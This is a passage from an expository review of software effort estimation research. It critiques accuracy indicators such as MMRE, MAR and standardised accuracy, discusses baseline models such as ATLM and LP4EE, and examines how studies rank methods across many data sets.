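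The same arithmetic shows a gap in the paper's explanation of the contradictory literature. Most of the older comparisons used MMRE by default, and two teams that both used MMRE on this population would disagree only about 1% of the time. Sampling variation of the kind simulated here therefore cannot explain why MMRE-based studies contradicted one another. Their projects must have come from different populations, or the teams must have set up the methods differently. *SW Cost Estimation* (2002), a working paper on the same question, had concluded that cross-validation combined with MMRE gives "completely arbitrary results" for methods such as analogy. The 2005 simulation showed almost the opposite, since MMRE gave nearly the same answer every time, though it is doubtful whether that answer was right.

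Tuning matters because estimation by analogy is a family of methods, which can average different numbers of past projects. Using only the closest project makes the estimate depend heavily on how that one project turned out. Averaging more projects reduces this noise but brings in projects of different sizes. In a typical simulated sample, the ten projects closest to a project of 100 function points would include some of around 500, and the estimate from their average effort would be nearly three times too high.

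The number of analogues can have a larger effect than the choice between analogy and regression. If all the analogues were the same size as the new project, the expected MAR would be 85% of mean effort with one analogue and would approach 61% with many. The expected MAR would be 57% for a log-log regression that recovered the true curve exactly.

Analogy also gets an unfair advantage when the same indicator is used to choose the number of analogues and to decide the winner. It gets the best of several dozen scores on the projects used for the comparison, while regression gets only one score. Regression still won on every indicator in the table except MMRE. Myrtveit and colleagues also tuned analogy by MBRE and then compared the methods on all the indicators. The pattern was similar but less consistent, so studies that tune by one measure and score by another may disagree even more. A stricter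 procedure would choose the number of analogues for each left-out project using only the other 39, so that the project being estimated had no influence on how the method was set up.

### An unexplained result for MMRE

The paper attributes analogy's 99.4% success on MMRE to tuning. It argues that a method tuned to minimize MMRE gives estimates below the central tendency of the data, while least-squares regression goes through the middle and so gets a worse MMRE. That would make sense for a formula with adjustable coefficients, because minimizing MMRE could lower the whole curve, but in this experiment the researchers could adjust only how many past efforts to average. An average estimates mean effort, however many projects it includes. Log-log regression, converted back to hours without a correction, estimates the median, which is 27% lower in this population. MMRE rewards low estimates,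 so it should have favoured regression.

The next table shows the expected scores if analogy estimated the mean perfectly and regression estimated the median perfectly. It gives MAR as a share of mean effort.

| Indicator | Analogy (mean) | Regression (median) | Better in theory | Winner in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMRE | 1.12 | 0.78 | Regression | Analogy |
| MMER | 0.61 | 0.78 | Analogy | Regression |
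| MBRE | 1.30 | 1.15 | Regression | Regression |
| MAR | 0.61 | 0.57 | Regression | Regression |
| Inverted balanced error | 0.43 | 0.41 | Regression | Regression |

The theoretical and simulated results agree on three indicators but conflict on MMRE and MMER. The MMRE conflict is too large to be due to chance. With 40 projects, the theoretical difference in MMRE is about 3.7 times its standard error, so regression should win on MMRE in almost every sample.

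Real analogy estimates are imperfect estimates of the mean, which makes the MMRE result harder to explain. With a single analogue of the right size, the expected MMRE is 1.37, higher than with many. Adding analogues of very different sizes also raises it, because small projects then get large overestimates. Correcting regression to predict the mean would not explain the result either, since it would only raise regression's expected MMRE to 1.12, analogy's best value.

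The theory is less decisive for MMER. An estimate based on one or two analogues is sometimes far too low, and MMER penalizes that heavily. But the researchers chose the number of analogues that minimized MMER, which should have avoided most of this problem.

The results would match the theory on all five indicators if the labels MMRE and MMER were swapped. A labeling mistake is only a guess, because the paper discusses and explains the results as printed.

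The indicators disagree either way, since MMRE and MMER favour different methods in both the theory and the printed results. Myrtveit and colleagues also suggest that so many papers may have found a new machine-learning technique better than regression because MMRE favours analogy, but this is less certain. If the theory is right, MMRE would have favoured log-log regression over analogy in such comparisons, and the success of the new techniques would need another explanation. MMRE could still have favoured the new techniques over a regression that predicted mean effort, if those techniques tended to give lower estimates.

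### How much depends on the design

The simulation favored regression. Its artificial projects followed a power curve with log-normal scatter, as log-log regression assumes, and their only known characteristic was size. Analogy's supporters recommend it when nobody knows the right formula and projects can resemble each other in several ways. Regression's wins are therefore weak evidence about which method is better in practice. The paper's main claim is about the procedure's consistency, and that claim does not depend on regression being the better method in general.

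The Finnish data did not clearly require a power curve. The fitted exponent was 1.05 with a standard error of 0.16, so effort could easily be proportional to size. Myrtveit and colleagues also fitted a straight line, effort = 877 + 8.77 × size, but rejected it because the scatter grew with size. A version of the line that allowed for this growth was no better than the power curve, so they chose the curve. They doubted that a steeper curve or more extreme errors would change their results, but reported no simulations of either.

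The simulation also uses 5.47 for mean effort, although that value describes median effort in the Finnish data. A simulated project therefore takes 27% less effort on average than the Finnish data imply for its size. This does not affect the results, because multiplying every effort by the same number does not change any of the winners.

Myrtveit and colleagues did not see how larger samples could make the results consistent. They were right about consistency between indicators, because larger samples would not reconcile two indicators that reward different summaries of effort. But they were probably wrong about consistency within one indicator. When one method has a better expected score than another, its chance of winning approaches 100% as the sample grows. Regression's 84.6% chance of winning on MAR corresponds to an average advantage of about one standard error with 40 projects. If the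 advantage per project stayed the same, about 100 projects would raise that chance to 95%. This estimate is rough, because analogy also improves when it has more projects to choose from.

The researchers also declared a winner in every sample without testing whether the difference was statistically significant. They gave two reasons: most comparisons before 1999 had not used such tests, and they did not expect tests to make MMRE and MMER agree. The second reason is plausible, but testing would greatly reduce the contradictions between samples judged by the same indicator. When regression's average advantage is one standard error, a test at the usual 5% level would find it significantly better on MAR in about 17% of samples and analogy significantly better in almost none. The rest would be inconclusive, which is more accurate than declaring a winner in each.

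Myrtveit and colleagues anticipate the objection that it may be reasonable to choose analogy on one sample and regression on another. They reply that this gives a project manager no usable advice, because the next project comes from the population, not the sample. This is a good reason for researchers to look for a method that works across the population. A company, however, has to use a model fitted to its own past projects. If a few unusual projects have distorted its regression curve, analogy may be the better choice, even if regression is better on average. But cross-validation on 40 projects is a noisy way to detect this.

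### When several indicators agree

Researchers often report several indicators and trust the method that wins on most of them. Myrtveit and Stensrud (2012) criticize this practice in *Validity and reliability of evaluation procedures in comparative studies of effort prediction models*. They argue that MMRE, MMER, MBRE and the inverted balanced error can each systematically select an inferior model, even when the indicators agree. When the indicators disagree, combining them only makes the conclusions less stable.

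The theoretical scores above show how agreement among indicators can mislead. Suppose a company needs estimates of mean effort for its budget, and one model predicts the mean perfectly while another predicts the median perfectly. The median model has the better expected score on MMRE, MBRE, MAR and the inverted balanced error, and a slightly better Pred(25), at 25% against 23%. The mean model, which the company needs, scores better only on MMER.

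The five indicators are not independent, because researchers calculate them from the same estimates and all five favor estimates below the mean when effort is log-normal. However, most of the indicators would pick the right model if the company wanted the median, so Myrtveit and Stensrud's criticism also depends on what the model should predict. Agreement between indicators is still useful evidence when they favor the quantity the company wants predicted.

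### The sampling error of MMRE and Pred(25)

Even when everyone accepts the indicator, its value on one data set is only an estimate of its value in the population. Port and Korte (2008), in *Comparative studies of the model evaluation criterions mmre and pred*, examined the two indicators from this angle, using standard errors and confidence intervals. A standard error describes how much a statistic typically varies from one sample to another. If s is the standard deviation of the MREs, p is the value of Pred(25) and n is the number of projects, the usual formulas are

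standard error of MMRE = s / √n

standard error of Pred(25) = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

An approximate 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed value.

Effort data as scattered as the Finnish projects' data give wide intervals. When every estimate equals the true median, MMRE is 0.78 and the MREs have a standard deviation of about 1.07. With 40 projects, the standard error of MMRE is 0.17 and its interval is about 0.45 to 1.11. Pred(25) is 25%, with an interval of about 12% to 39%. A study would need about 440 projects to estimate this MMRE to within 0.1, and about 290 to estimate Pred(25) to within five percentage points. Most data sets in this field are much smaller, so the second decimal place of a published MMRE usually means very little.

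The formula for MMRE is only approximate in small samples, because a few large overestimates produce most of the variation. A sample without any of them will have a low MMRE and a misleadingly narrow interval. Bootstrapping handles the skew somewhat better. It repeatedly draws n projects at random from the data set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the indicator each time to measure how much it varies. But it cannot add extreme projects that the original sample missed.

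Separate intervals are also a poor way to compare two methods tested on the same projects. A project that takes unexpectedly little effort tends to raise the MRE of both methods, so much of the variation cancels out when a researcher subtracts one from the other. The researcher should calculate the difference for each project and find a confidence interval for the mean difference. For perfect estimates of the mean and the median, the two approaches give very different impressions:

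| Quantity (40 projects) | Expected value | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| MMRE, estimates of the mean | 1.12 | 0.63 to 1.61 |
| MMRE, estimates of the median | 0.78 | 0.45 to 1.11 |
| Difference in MMRE | 0.34 | 0.16 to 0.52 |

The interval for the difference excludes zero, so 40 projects are enough to show a statistically significant difference in MMRE, even though the first two intervals overlap widely. But the two sets of estimates differ only in which summary they report, so this difference does not show which forecaster is better.

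## Does comparison with random guessing solve the problem?

A MAR of 300 hours is hard to interpret because it could be excellent for large projects and useless for small ones. In 2012, Shepperd and MacDonell proposed comparing each method's MAR with that of random guessing. Under their framework, researchers check whether a method does better than guessing, whether its advantage over another method could be due to chance, and whether that advantage is large enough to matter in practice. Shepperd (2011) had outlined the approach in *New ideas and emerging research*.

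Comparison with random guessing is a good way to identify methods that do not work at all, but it is a weak test because an estimator who knows nothing about a particular project can still beat random guessing easily. It also cannot settle the dispute over indicators, because it ranks methods on any one data set exactly as MAR does.

### How standardised accuracy works

To guess a project's effort, the researcher copies the effort of another project in the same data set, chosen at random with equal chances. The researcher does this for every project and calculates the MAR, then repeats the whole process, typically 1,000 times. If MAR₀ is the average of these results, a method's standardised accuracy (SA) is

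SA = (1 − MAR / MAR₀) × 100

A perfect method has an SA of 100%, guessing has an SA of 0%, and a method that does worse than guessing has a negative SA.

In the earlier example, three projects took 10, 100 and 1,000 hours. The differences between pairs of projects are 90, 900 and 990 hours, so random guessing has an average error of 660 hours. Method A's MAR of 3.3 hours gives an SA of 99.5%, and method B's 166.7 hours gives 75%.

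A researcher can also use the 1,000 runs as a significance test. The researcher finds the 5% quantile, which is the MAR that only the best 5% of the runs matched or beat. If a method's MAR is lower than that, random guessing would have less than a one in 20 chance of doing as well. The test makes no assumptions about how effort is distributed.

For practical importance, Shepperd and MacDonell use an effect size called Glass's delta, which divides the improvement by a standard deviation:

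Δ = (MAR₀ − MAR) / s₀

Here s₀ is the standard deviation of the absolute errors from random guessing. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, an effect of about 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The same formula can compare a new method with an established one if the established method replaces guessing.

### Three published studies reanalysed

Shepperd and MacDonell applied the framework to three earlier studies that Shepperd had co-written. They chose these studies mainly for convenience, but also because Shepperd wanted to show that he was as "culpable" as anyone else in the field. They found problems "depressingly easy" to identify but did not claim that the studies were representative.

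| Data set | Method | MMRE | MAR | SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, 16 projects | Analogy variant | 99% | 331.6 | −17% |
| | Regression to the mean | 84% | 291.6 | −3% |
| | Guessing | 86% | 283.0 | 0% |
| Telecom1, 18 projects | Analogy | 38.8% | 136.0 | 49.5% |
| | Stepwise regression | 85.6% | 124.7 | 53.7% |
| | Guessing | 237.1% | 269.2 | 0% |
| Desharnais, 77 projects | Analogy | 52% | 2,265 | 45.4% |
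| | Analogy, selected characteristics | 46% | 1,794 | 56.8% |
| | Analogy, selected characteristics and projects | 31% | 1,346 | 67.6% |
| | Guessing | 142% | 4,149 | 0% |

The SA needed to pass the 5% test was 26% on the Atkinson data, 25% on Telecom1 and 14% on Desharnais.

The Atkinson study tested a proposal to improve analogy by moving unusual productivity figures toward the average. It concluded that the adjustment helped, and all three indicators support that conclusion. But guessing had a lower MAR than analogy with or without the adjustment, so the improvement had no practical use. The researchers missed this because they did not know what a reasonable MAR or MMRE would be for these projects.

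With 16 projects, the data fail to show that either method can predict effort, but they do not prove that the methods are worse than guessing in general. The MARs of the random runs were spread roughly symmetrically, with the 5% quantile about 72 below the middle, so about 13% of the runs would have done even worse than the analogy method. Shepperd and MacDonell also caution that both methods assumed effort was proportional to size, which is not standard for analogy.

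On Telecom1, the original study preferred analogy because its MMRE was less than half that of regression. Regression has a slightly lower MAR, but a Mann-Whitney test on the absolute residuals gives p = 0.714. The paper's summary of the three studies says that the preference reverses, but the test does not show that regression is more accurate. With only 18 projects, the large p-value is also weak evidence that the two methods are equally accurate. A paired test would have been more suitable, because both methods estimated the same projects and the Mann-Whitney test treats the two sets of errors as independent.

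Much of the disagreement between the indicators comes from one project, which took 992 hours but was estimated at 123 by analogy. The MRE is only 0.88 because the estimate was too low, but the error of 869 hours accounts for more than a third of analogy's MAR. If analogy had estimated about 330 hours for this project, the two methods would have tied on MAR. Shepperd and MacDonell rightly blame MMRE for concealing the error, but a ranking by MAR that depends on a single project isn't very reliable either.

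They also object to judging regression by MMRE because regression minimizes squared errors. The same objection applies to MAR, which is lowest when estimates equal the median, while least squares estimates the mean.

The Desharnais study tested whether an automatic search could improve estimation by analogy by choosing which project characteristics to compare and which past projects to keep. Both improvements over standard analogy were statistically significant, with p = 0.035 when the search selected only characteristics and p < 0.0001 when it also selected projects. MMRE and MAR rank the three versions in the same order, so the objection here concerns the size of the improvements.

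### Why the best method had only a medium effect

The best version of analogy had an effect size of 0.66 relative to guessing. Shepperd and MacDonell call this "quite sobering" and suggest that it helps explain why comparisons of methods are so unstable. However, the formula limits how large the effect size can be. A perfect method would have a MAR of zero, so its effect size on the Desharnais data would be 4,149 / 4,220, or 0.98. The best version of analogy achieved about two thirds of that.

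In fact, delta relative to guessing contains no information about a method that SA does not already provide. Combining the two formulas gives

Δ = (SA / 100) × (MAR₀ / s₀)

and the second factor is the same for every method tested on a data set. On the Desharnais data it is 0.98, so an SA of 67.6% always corresponds to an effect of 0.66, and a "large" effect would require an SA of about 81%. With more skewed data, the limit is lower. If effort were log-normal with a standard deviation of 1 on the log scale, even perfect estimates would have an effect size of only about 0.68, which is medium on Cohen's scale.

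Comparisons between two methods have a similar problem. Selecting characteristics lowered analogy's MAR by 471 hours per project, from 2,265 to 1,794, or 21%. Because the effect size is 0.177, Shepperd and MacDonell consider the improvement too small to justify preferring the new version. Selecting projects as well lowers MAR by another 448 hours, which they also consider too small. Yet the two steps together have an effect size of 0.345, which they consider a small but worthwhile improvement.

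They have a good reason to look beyond statistical significance, because a company may not want to adopt a complicated method for a slight gain. But whether 471 hours is a slight gain depends on what those hours cost and how much work the new method requires. Delta divides the gain by the variation in errors between projects, which is large whenever a data set contains both small and very large projects.

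The definition of s₀ is also ambiguous. Shepperd and MacDonell call it the standard deviation "of the random guessing strategy", which could mean the variation between individual errors or between the 1,000 average errors. Their figure of 4,220 for the Desharnais dataset must refer to individual errors, because the averages have a standard deviation of only about 360, judging by the 5% quantile. Someone who used the standard deviation of the averages would report an effect size of about 7.8 instead of 0.66.

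### What an estimator can score without knowing the project

MAR₀ is the average error of many random guesses. Shepperd and MacDonell incorrectly state that over many runs it converges on the result of using the sample mean. Averaging the guesses would give the mean, but the simulation calculates the error of each guess before averaging. In the three-project example, guesses for the 100-hour project are 10 or 1,000 hours, with errors of 90 and 900 and an average error of 495. The average guess is 505 hours, which has an error of 405, because the low guess partly cancels out the high one.

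MAR₀ actually converges on the average difference between pairs of projects:

MAR₀ = Σ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (n(n − 1)), summed over all i ≠ j

This average is usually much larger than the error of a sensible constant estimate. Suppose efforts follow an exponential distribution, a right-skewed distribution in which small projects are the most common. If the mean is m, the average difference between two projects is also m. The median is 0.693m, and always estimating the median gives a MAR of 0.693m. The resulting SA is

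(1 − 0.693) × 100 ≈ 31%

An estimator can therefore score 31% by giving the same figure for every project. Other distributions give similar results:

| Distribution of effort | SA, always the median | SA, always the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 29% | 29% |
| Exponential | 31% | 26% |
| Log-normal, σ = 0.6 | 31% | 28% |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 34% | 26% |

These figures are for an estimator who knows the median or mean exactly. In practice, the estimator would have to work it out from past projects, which makes the estimates somewhat less accurate when there are few projects. With enough projects, always estimating the median gives an SA between 0% and 50% whatever the distribution.

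This weakens the significance test. If effort were exponentially distributed in all three data sets, estimating every project at the median would pass easily on Desharnais, where the threshold was 14%, and narrowly on the other two. Failing the test, as happened on the Atkinson data, does suggest that a method isn't predicting usefully, but passing doesn't show that the method accounts for how projects differ.

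The published figures allow a rough correction for Desharnais. The absolute errors of random guessing had a mean of 4,149 hours and a standard deviation of 4,220. These would be equal if effort were exponentially distributed, and nearly equal if it were log-normal with a σ of 0.6. Under either distribution, always estimating the median would give a MAR of about 2,900 hours. Standard analogy reduces the error by about 21% relative to that figure, compared with 45% relative to guessing. For the best version, the reductions are about 53% and 68%. The ranking is the same, but standard analogy looks much less impressive.

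Lavazza and Morasca (2017), in *On the evaluation of effort estimation models*, make the same criticism of SA: a random reference model sets "too low a bar". They propose a general framework for building accuracy indicators by comparing a model with a reference model, and use constant estimates as the reference. They apply it to both absolute and squared errors. The natural constant is the median for absolute errors and the mean for squared errors, since these are the constants that are hardest to beat. With squared errors and the mean, the comparison becomes the familiar R² statistic:

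R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the mean effort. A company can then tell directly whether a method is better than ignoring the differences between projects.

A smaller objection concerns how researchers calculate MAR₀. *Exact Mean Absolute Error of Baseline Predictor, MARP0* (Langdon, Dolado and colleagues, 2016) points out that the simulation excludes some correct guesses, because a project can never receive its own effort as the guess. The paper argues that this makes MAR₀ slightly too large and SA slightly too high, and that researchers can practically calculate an unbiased MAR₀ exactly for the usual data sets. The 77 Desharnais projects form only 2,926 pairs, so a computer can calculate it almost instantly.

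Including the correct guesses multiplies MAR₀ by (n − 1)/n. This would lower regression's SA on the 18 Telecom1 projects from 53.7% to about 51%, and the best SA on Desharnais by only half a percentage point. Whether the exclusion is an error is debatable, because someone guessing the effort of a new project does not have that project's actual effort to choose from. Leave-one-out cross-validation excludes it for the same reason. The exact calculation is still worth using because it removes random variation between simulations, though the 5% test requires the simulated runs.

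### SA keeps MAR's preferences

Later studies adopted SA partly because they considered it unbiased. *An empirical evaluation of ensemble adjustment methods for analogy-based effort estimation* (2017) uses the whole framework, including the 5% test and the effect size, and describes MAR as unbiased. *Agile Effort Estimation* (2022), which studies story points, the relative units agile teams use to size tasks, makes a similar claim about its measures, including SA.

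Dividing MAR by a constant does not change which estimate minimizes it, so estimating the median still gives the best SA. In the exponential example, estimating the median gives an SA of 31% and estimating the mean gives 26%. Shepperd and MacDonell deliberately left bias out of their framework, but acknowledged that it might matter to someone managing a portfolio of projects. Large projects also have the same influence on SA as on MAR.

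SA has no units, but comparing its scores across data sets can still be misleading, because SA also depends on how much the projects differ in size. Suppose a model always gives the true median effort for a project of a given size, and actual effort scatters around it log-normally with a σ of 0.6. If all the projects are the same size, the model's SA is 31%. If their sizes vary log-normally with a σ of 1 and effort is proportional to size, its SA is about 62%. The estimates are equally precise in percentage terms in both cases, but guessing is much less accurate when sizes vary. A higher SA can therefore mean only that project size was more informative about effort in that data set.

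### Stronger baselines

A researcher proposing a complicated new method needs to show that it improves on a simple one. Beating a constant does not show this, since a basic regression on project size may also beat a constant. Whigham, Owen and MacDonell (2015), in *A Baseline Model for Software Effort Estimation*, therefore proposed a standard regression for every new method to beat. In *Communications of the ACM*, Whigham compares this baseline to the qualifying time an athlete must meet to compete internationally.

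Their automatically transformed linear model (ATLM) is an ordinary multiple regression with one extra step. The program tries the original values, logarithms and square roots of effort and every other numerical variable, and keeps the least skewed version of each. It fits the regression to the transformed data and converts the estimates back to hours or months. The model needs no tuning, and the same data always give the same estimates. Whigham and colleagues deliberately left out refinements such as stepwise selection because they wanted a dependable standard rather than the best possible model.

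They compared ATLM with published results for neural networks, including ensembles of several networks. In both studies, the researchers held out ten random projects for testing and repeated this 30 times for each data set. The last column shows another measure, RE*, for ATLM only.

| Data set | MMRE, ATLM | MMRE, best network | Pred(25), ATLM | Pred(25), best network | RE*, ATLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
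| Cocomo81 | 0.44 | 2.79 | 43% | 16% | 0.30 |
| Desharnais | 0.39 | 0.47 | 44% | 42% | 0.85 |
| OrgAll | 0.73 | 0.73 | 30% | 26% | 0.87 |

ATLM did about as well as the networks on two data sets and far better on Cocomo81. The Cocomo81 data suit it unusually well because they describe projects by the cost factors that the COCOMO formula multiplies together, and taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Whigham and colleagues did not test any of the differences for statistical significance, and their random splits differed from those in the original study. They also compared ATLM with a hybrid of analogy and an optimization technique, whose inventors had reported that it beat neural networks and regression. ATLM did about as well as the hybrid on both data sets tested, although Whigham and colleagues had to read the hybrid's scores off bar charts.

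MMRE may make ATLM look better than it is in these comparisons, because estimates converted back from logarithms tend to be lower than the mean. ATLM does less well on RE*, which is the variance of the residuals divided by the variance of the actual efforts. Lower values are better, and any constant estimate scores 1. ATLM averaged 0.85 on Desharnais and 0.87 on OrgAll, only a little better than a constant, though the values varied very widely from one split to another.

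RE* ignores consistent errors because it uses the variance of the residuals, so a method that always estimates exactly 5,000 hours too much has a perfect RE* of zero. The standard deviation that Foss and colleagues used avoids this by measuring residuals from zero rather than from their mean.

The choice of test projects affected ATLM's results even though the method involves no randomness. On Cocomo81, its RE* was 0.30 with the random splits and 0.68 in a cross-validation with ten groups of projects. RE* also changed noticeably when Whigham and colleagues repeated the cross-validation with different groups. They conclude that a new method and the baseline should always be tested on the same splits. Using the same splits is a more useful safeguard than a standard score such as SA, because it removes a source of disagreement that no indicator can correct.

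Sarro and Petrozziello (2018), in *Linear Programming as a Baseline for Software Effort Estimation*, proposed an alternative called LP4EE. It estimates effort as a weighted sum of a project's characteristics and chooses the weights that minimize the sum of absolute residuals. Linear programming, a standard technique for minimizing a linear total under linear constraints, can solve this by giving each project an extra variable tᵢ:

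minimize t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ, subject to tᵢ ≥ yᵢ − ŷᵢ and tᵢ ≥ ŷᵢ − yᵢ

The constraints prevent tᵢ from being smaller than the project's absolute error, and minimizing the total pushes it down until the two are equal.

LP4EE was more accurate than ATLM in 17% of the experiments, and more robust to different data splits and cross-validation methods in 44% of cases. Its accuracy advantage is therefore limited, and its stability is the better argument for using it. LP4EE also has an advantage whenever researchers score methods by MAR or SA, because it is fitted by minimizing the same absolute errors. A fair comparison would need a baseline that estimates the same summary of effort, such as the mean or the median, as the new method.

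In *Hyperparameter Optimization for Effort Estimation*, Xia, Krishna and colleagues (2018) used the ATLM and LP4EE baselines as benchmarks on 945 projects from nine sources. They studied automatic tuning, in which a program searches for the settings that make a prediction method most accurate, and reported large improvements in relative error and SA. The best settings differed widely between data sets, so a comparison that leaves the competing methods at their default settings can be unfair to them. ATLM and LP4EE avoid this problem because they need little or no tuning. But even a standard baseline can vary between studies. Xia and colleagues wrote their own version of ATLM because they found no source code online, although Whigham and colleagues had published a reference implementation with their paper.

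## Do rankings settle when many data sets and indicators are combined?

Comparing a new method with a simple baseline shows whether it is worth using, but not which worthwhile method is best. To find out, several research groups have run dozens or hundreds of methods on many data sets and compared them using several indicators and significance tests. Each study's ranking was stable under its own checks. However, the rankings have different methods at the top, and they are based on fewer independent projects than the number of tests suggests.

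### Stable rankings with different winners

Jalali (2008), in *Evaluation bias in effort estimation*, compared 312 combinations of prediction techniques and data-preparation steps on two data sets, COC81 and NASA93. Both describe projects in the format of COCOMO, whose formula is

effort = a × size^b × EM₁ × EM₂ × … × EM₁₅

where each EM is a published multiplier for one cost factor. Jalali scored the methods by absolute residual, by error relative to the actual and by error relative to the estimate. Four methods came out best, and this result held across the indicators, the data sets and repeated random runs. All four were based on local calibration, which keeps the published multipliers and adjusts only a and b to local projects. The journal account of this project, published in 2010, counted 158 methods instead of 312 but also ended with four winners, after dividing the data into hundreds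 of random subsets.

The agreement between indicators is informative here because two of the three have opposite biases, so a method is unlikely to score best on both just by estimating low.

Jalali attributed the instability of earlier rankings to tests that compare average errors, and instead used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks. Ranks limit the influence of a few enormous errors, but those may be the errors a company cares about most. Suppose method X misses by 90 hours on nine projects and by 2,000 hours on a tenth, while method Y misses by 100 hours on all ten. X does clearly better on the Mann-Whitney test, although its MAR is 281 hours and Y's is 100.

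Keung, Kocaguneli and Menzies (2013) obtained a different ranking in *Finding conclusion stability for selecting the best effort predictor*, when they tested 90 methods on 20 data sets with seven indicators. They used the Wilcoxon test at the 5% level and concluded that stable rankings are now possible, with regression trees and analogy-based methods at the top. A separate check using only MRE and a new ranking algorithm gave the same result.

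Dejaeger, Verbeke and colleagues (2012) reached a different conclusion again in *Data Mining Techniques for Software Effort Estimation*. They compared 13 techniques, one of them in four versions, on nine data sets of 62 to 1,160 projects. Log-log regression was the best overall on all three of their indicators: median MRE, Pred(25) and Spearman's rank correlation between estimates and actuals. It had the best median MRE on seven of the nine data sets. Two kinds of neural network did significantly worse, even on the largest data set, which should have suited flexible methods best.

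| Study | Methods | Data sets | Indicators | Test | Best methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jalali | 312 | 2 | 3 | Mann-Whitney | Local calibration of COCOMO |
| Keung and colleagues | 90 | 20 | 7 | Wilcoxon | Regression trees, analogy |
| Dejaeger and colleagues | 16 | 9 | 3 | Friedman, Bonferroni-Dunn | Log-log regression |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Local calibration needs COCOMO's cost factors, so it cannot be applied to data sets that lack them, such as Desharnais. Dejaeger and colleagues found no significant difference between calibrated COCOMO and log-log regression on the two data sets that had these factors, which is unsurprising because the methods are so similar. Log-log regression also did not significantly outperform regression trees or several versions of analogy on median MRE.

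Menzies, Mathew and colleagues (2016) later confirmed that a COCOMO formula published in 2000 still gave the best predictions for projects recorded in the COCOMO format, which they called a negative result after decades of work on alternatives. Boehm, who created COCOMO, was a co-author, so researcher bias is possible here too. Dejaeger and colleagues point out that the original COCOMO was built on 56 of the 63 projects in COC81. Leaving out a project and recalibrating a and b does not remove that project's influence on the multipliers. Success on the NASA data is therefore better evidence for COCOMO than success on COC81.

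### Is log-log regression best, or just best at estimating the median?

Like Pred(25), median MRE gives its best scores to estimates fairly close to the median when effort is log-normal. With a standard deviation of 0.6 on the log scale, the estimate that minimises median MRE is about 77% of mean effort, while the median is 84%. This gives log-log regression an advantage over ordinary least squares, which estimates the mean, so part of the gap between their scores may reflect only this difference in what they estimate.

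The rank correlation helps to separate the two explanations. It is

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a project's rank by estimate and its rank by actual effort. Multiplying every estimate by a constant leaves it unchanged, so a method gains nothing by estimating the median instead of the mean. Log-log regression still came first. This suggests that it really did order the projects better, though a method whose estimates were all ten times too high could also have a perfect rank correlation.

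Log-log regression missed first place on median MRE in two of the nine data sets, Euroclear and USP05. These were also two of the only three sets in which the logarithms of the data clearly departed from a normal distribution. If log-log regression's lead depends on how close to normal the logarithms are, different methods may be best for different kinds of project. The pattern could easily be a coincidence, though, because two data sets chosen at random from the nine would both fall among those three about 8% of the time.

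Dejaeger and colleagues also found that removing uninformative project characteristics made estimates significantly more accurate, and that two to ten characteristics were usually enough. The gain in accuracy is probably exaggerated because, for the larger data sets, they used the same test projects to choose which characteristics to drop and to compute the final scores.

### Counting wins, ties and losses

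Researchers who compare many methods often combine the results by counting wins, ties and losses. They take two methods, one data set and one indicator, and test whether the methods' errors differ significantly. If they don't, each method gets a tie. Otherwise, the method that scores better on the indicator gets a win and the other a loss. They repeat this for every pair of methods, every data set and every indicator, and add up the results.

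Suppose A, B and C are compared by MAR on two data sets. On the larger one, A beats B and C, and B ties with C. On the smaller one, every pair ties.

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 1 |

Method A ranks first whether researchers count wins, losses or the difference between them, but in other cases the choice changes the ranking. For example, a method that beats half of its rivals and loses to the other half ranks above one that ties with every rival if researchers count wins, but below it if they count losses.

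Comparing every pair of 90 methods on 20 data sets with seven indicators takes 560,700 tests. If all the methods were equally good, testing at the 5% level would still produce about 28,000 false wins. These would be spread unevenly, because the same projects and estimates feed into many of the tests. A method that happened to suit a few influential projects could gain hundreds of wins.

Dejaeger and colleagues used a more cautious approach that treats each data set as a single observation. They ranked the 16 methods from best to worst on each data set and averaged each method's ranks. The Friedman test then shows whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, the Bonferroni-Dunn test gives the smallest difference in average rank that counts as significant:

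critical distance = q × √( k(k + 1) / (6P) )

Here k is the number of methods, P is the number of data sets, and q depends on the significance level and the number of comparisons. For 16 methods and nine data sets, the paper gives a critical distance of 7.08 places at the 1% level. A method that ranked first on every data set could therefore not be separated at that level from one with an average rank of 8, which is close to the average of all 16 ranks, 8.5. Halving the distance would take 36 data sets.

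### Sorting methods into groups with Scott-Knott

In pairwise tests, method A may tie with B, and B with C, while A beats C, which leaves it unclear whether B belongs with the best methods. Mittas and Angelis (2013), in *Ranking and Clustering Software Cost Estimation Models through a Multiple Comparisons Algorithm*, avoid this problem with the Scott-Knott procedure, a statistical algorithm from the 1970s that divides methods into non-overlapping groups. They applied it to 11 methods and six data sets, mainly to show its usefulness for comparing methods.

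The procedure sorts the methods by average error and considers every place where it could cut the list in two. For each cut it calculates B, the between-group sum of squares, which is large when the two groups have very different averages. It picks the cut with the largest B and tests whether the separation could be due to chance. If the cut is significant, it repeats these steps inside each group until no further cut is significant.

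Suppose four methods, tested on 40 projects, have MARs of 300, 320, 480 and 500 hours. Cutting after the first method or after the third gives a B of about 13,300. Cutting in the middle gives groups that average 310 and 490 hours, and a B of 32,400. The test statistic for this cut is

λ = π / (2(π − 2)) × B / σ²

σ² = (Σ(mᵢ − m̄)² + νs²) / (k + ν)

where mᵢ are the k methods' average errors, m̄ is their overall average, s is the standard error of each average and ν is the number of degrees of freedom behind s, here 117. If s is 40 hours, λ is about 24.5, well above the critical value of about 8.7 at the 5% level. Neither pair can be split further, so there are two groups of two.

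If the errors were more scattered and s were 100 hours, λ would be only about 4.5, and all four methods would form a single group even though their MARs had not changed.

The clear boundaries can mislead when methods differ gradually. With MARs of 300, 350, 400 and 450 hours and an s of 20, the procedure makes one cut, between 350 and 400. This puts the methods at 350 and 400 in different groups, although they are no further apart than the methods at 300 and 350, which share a group.

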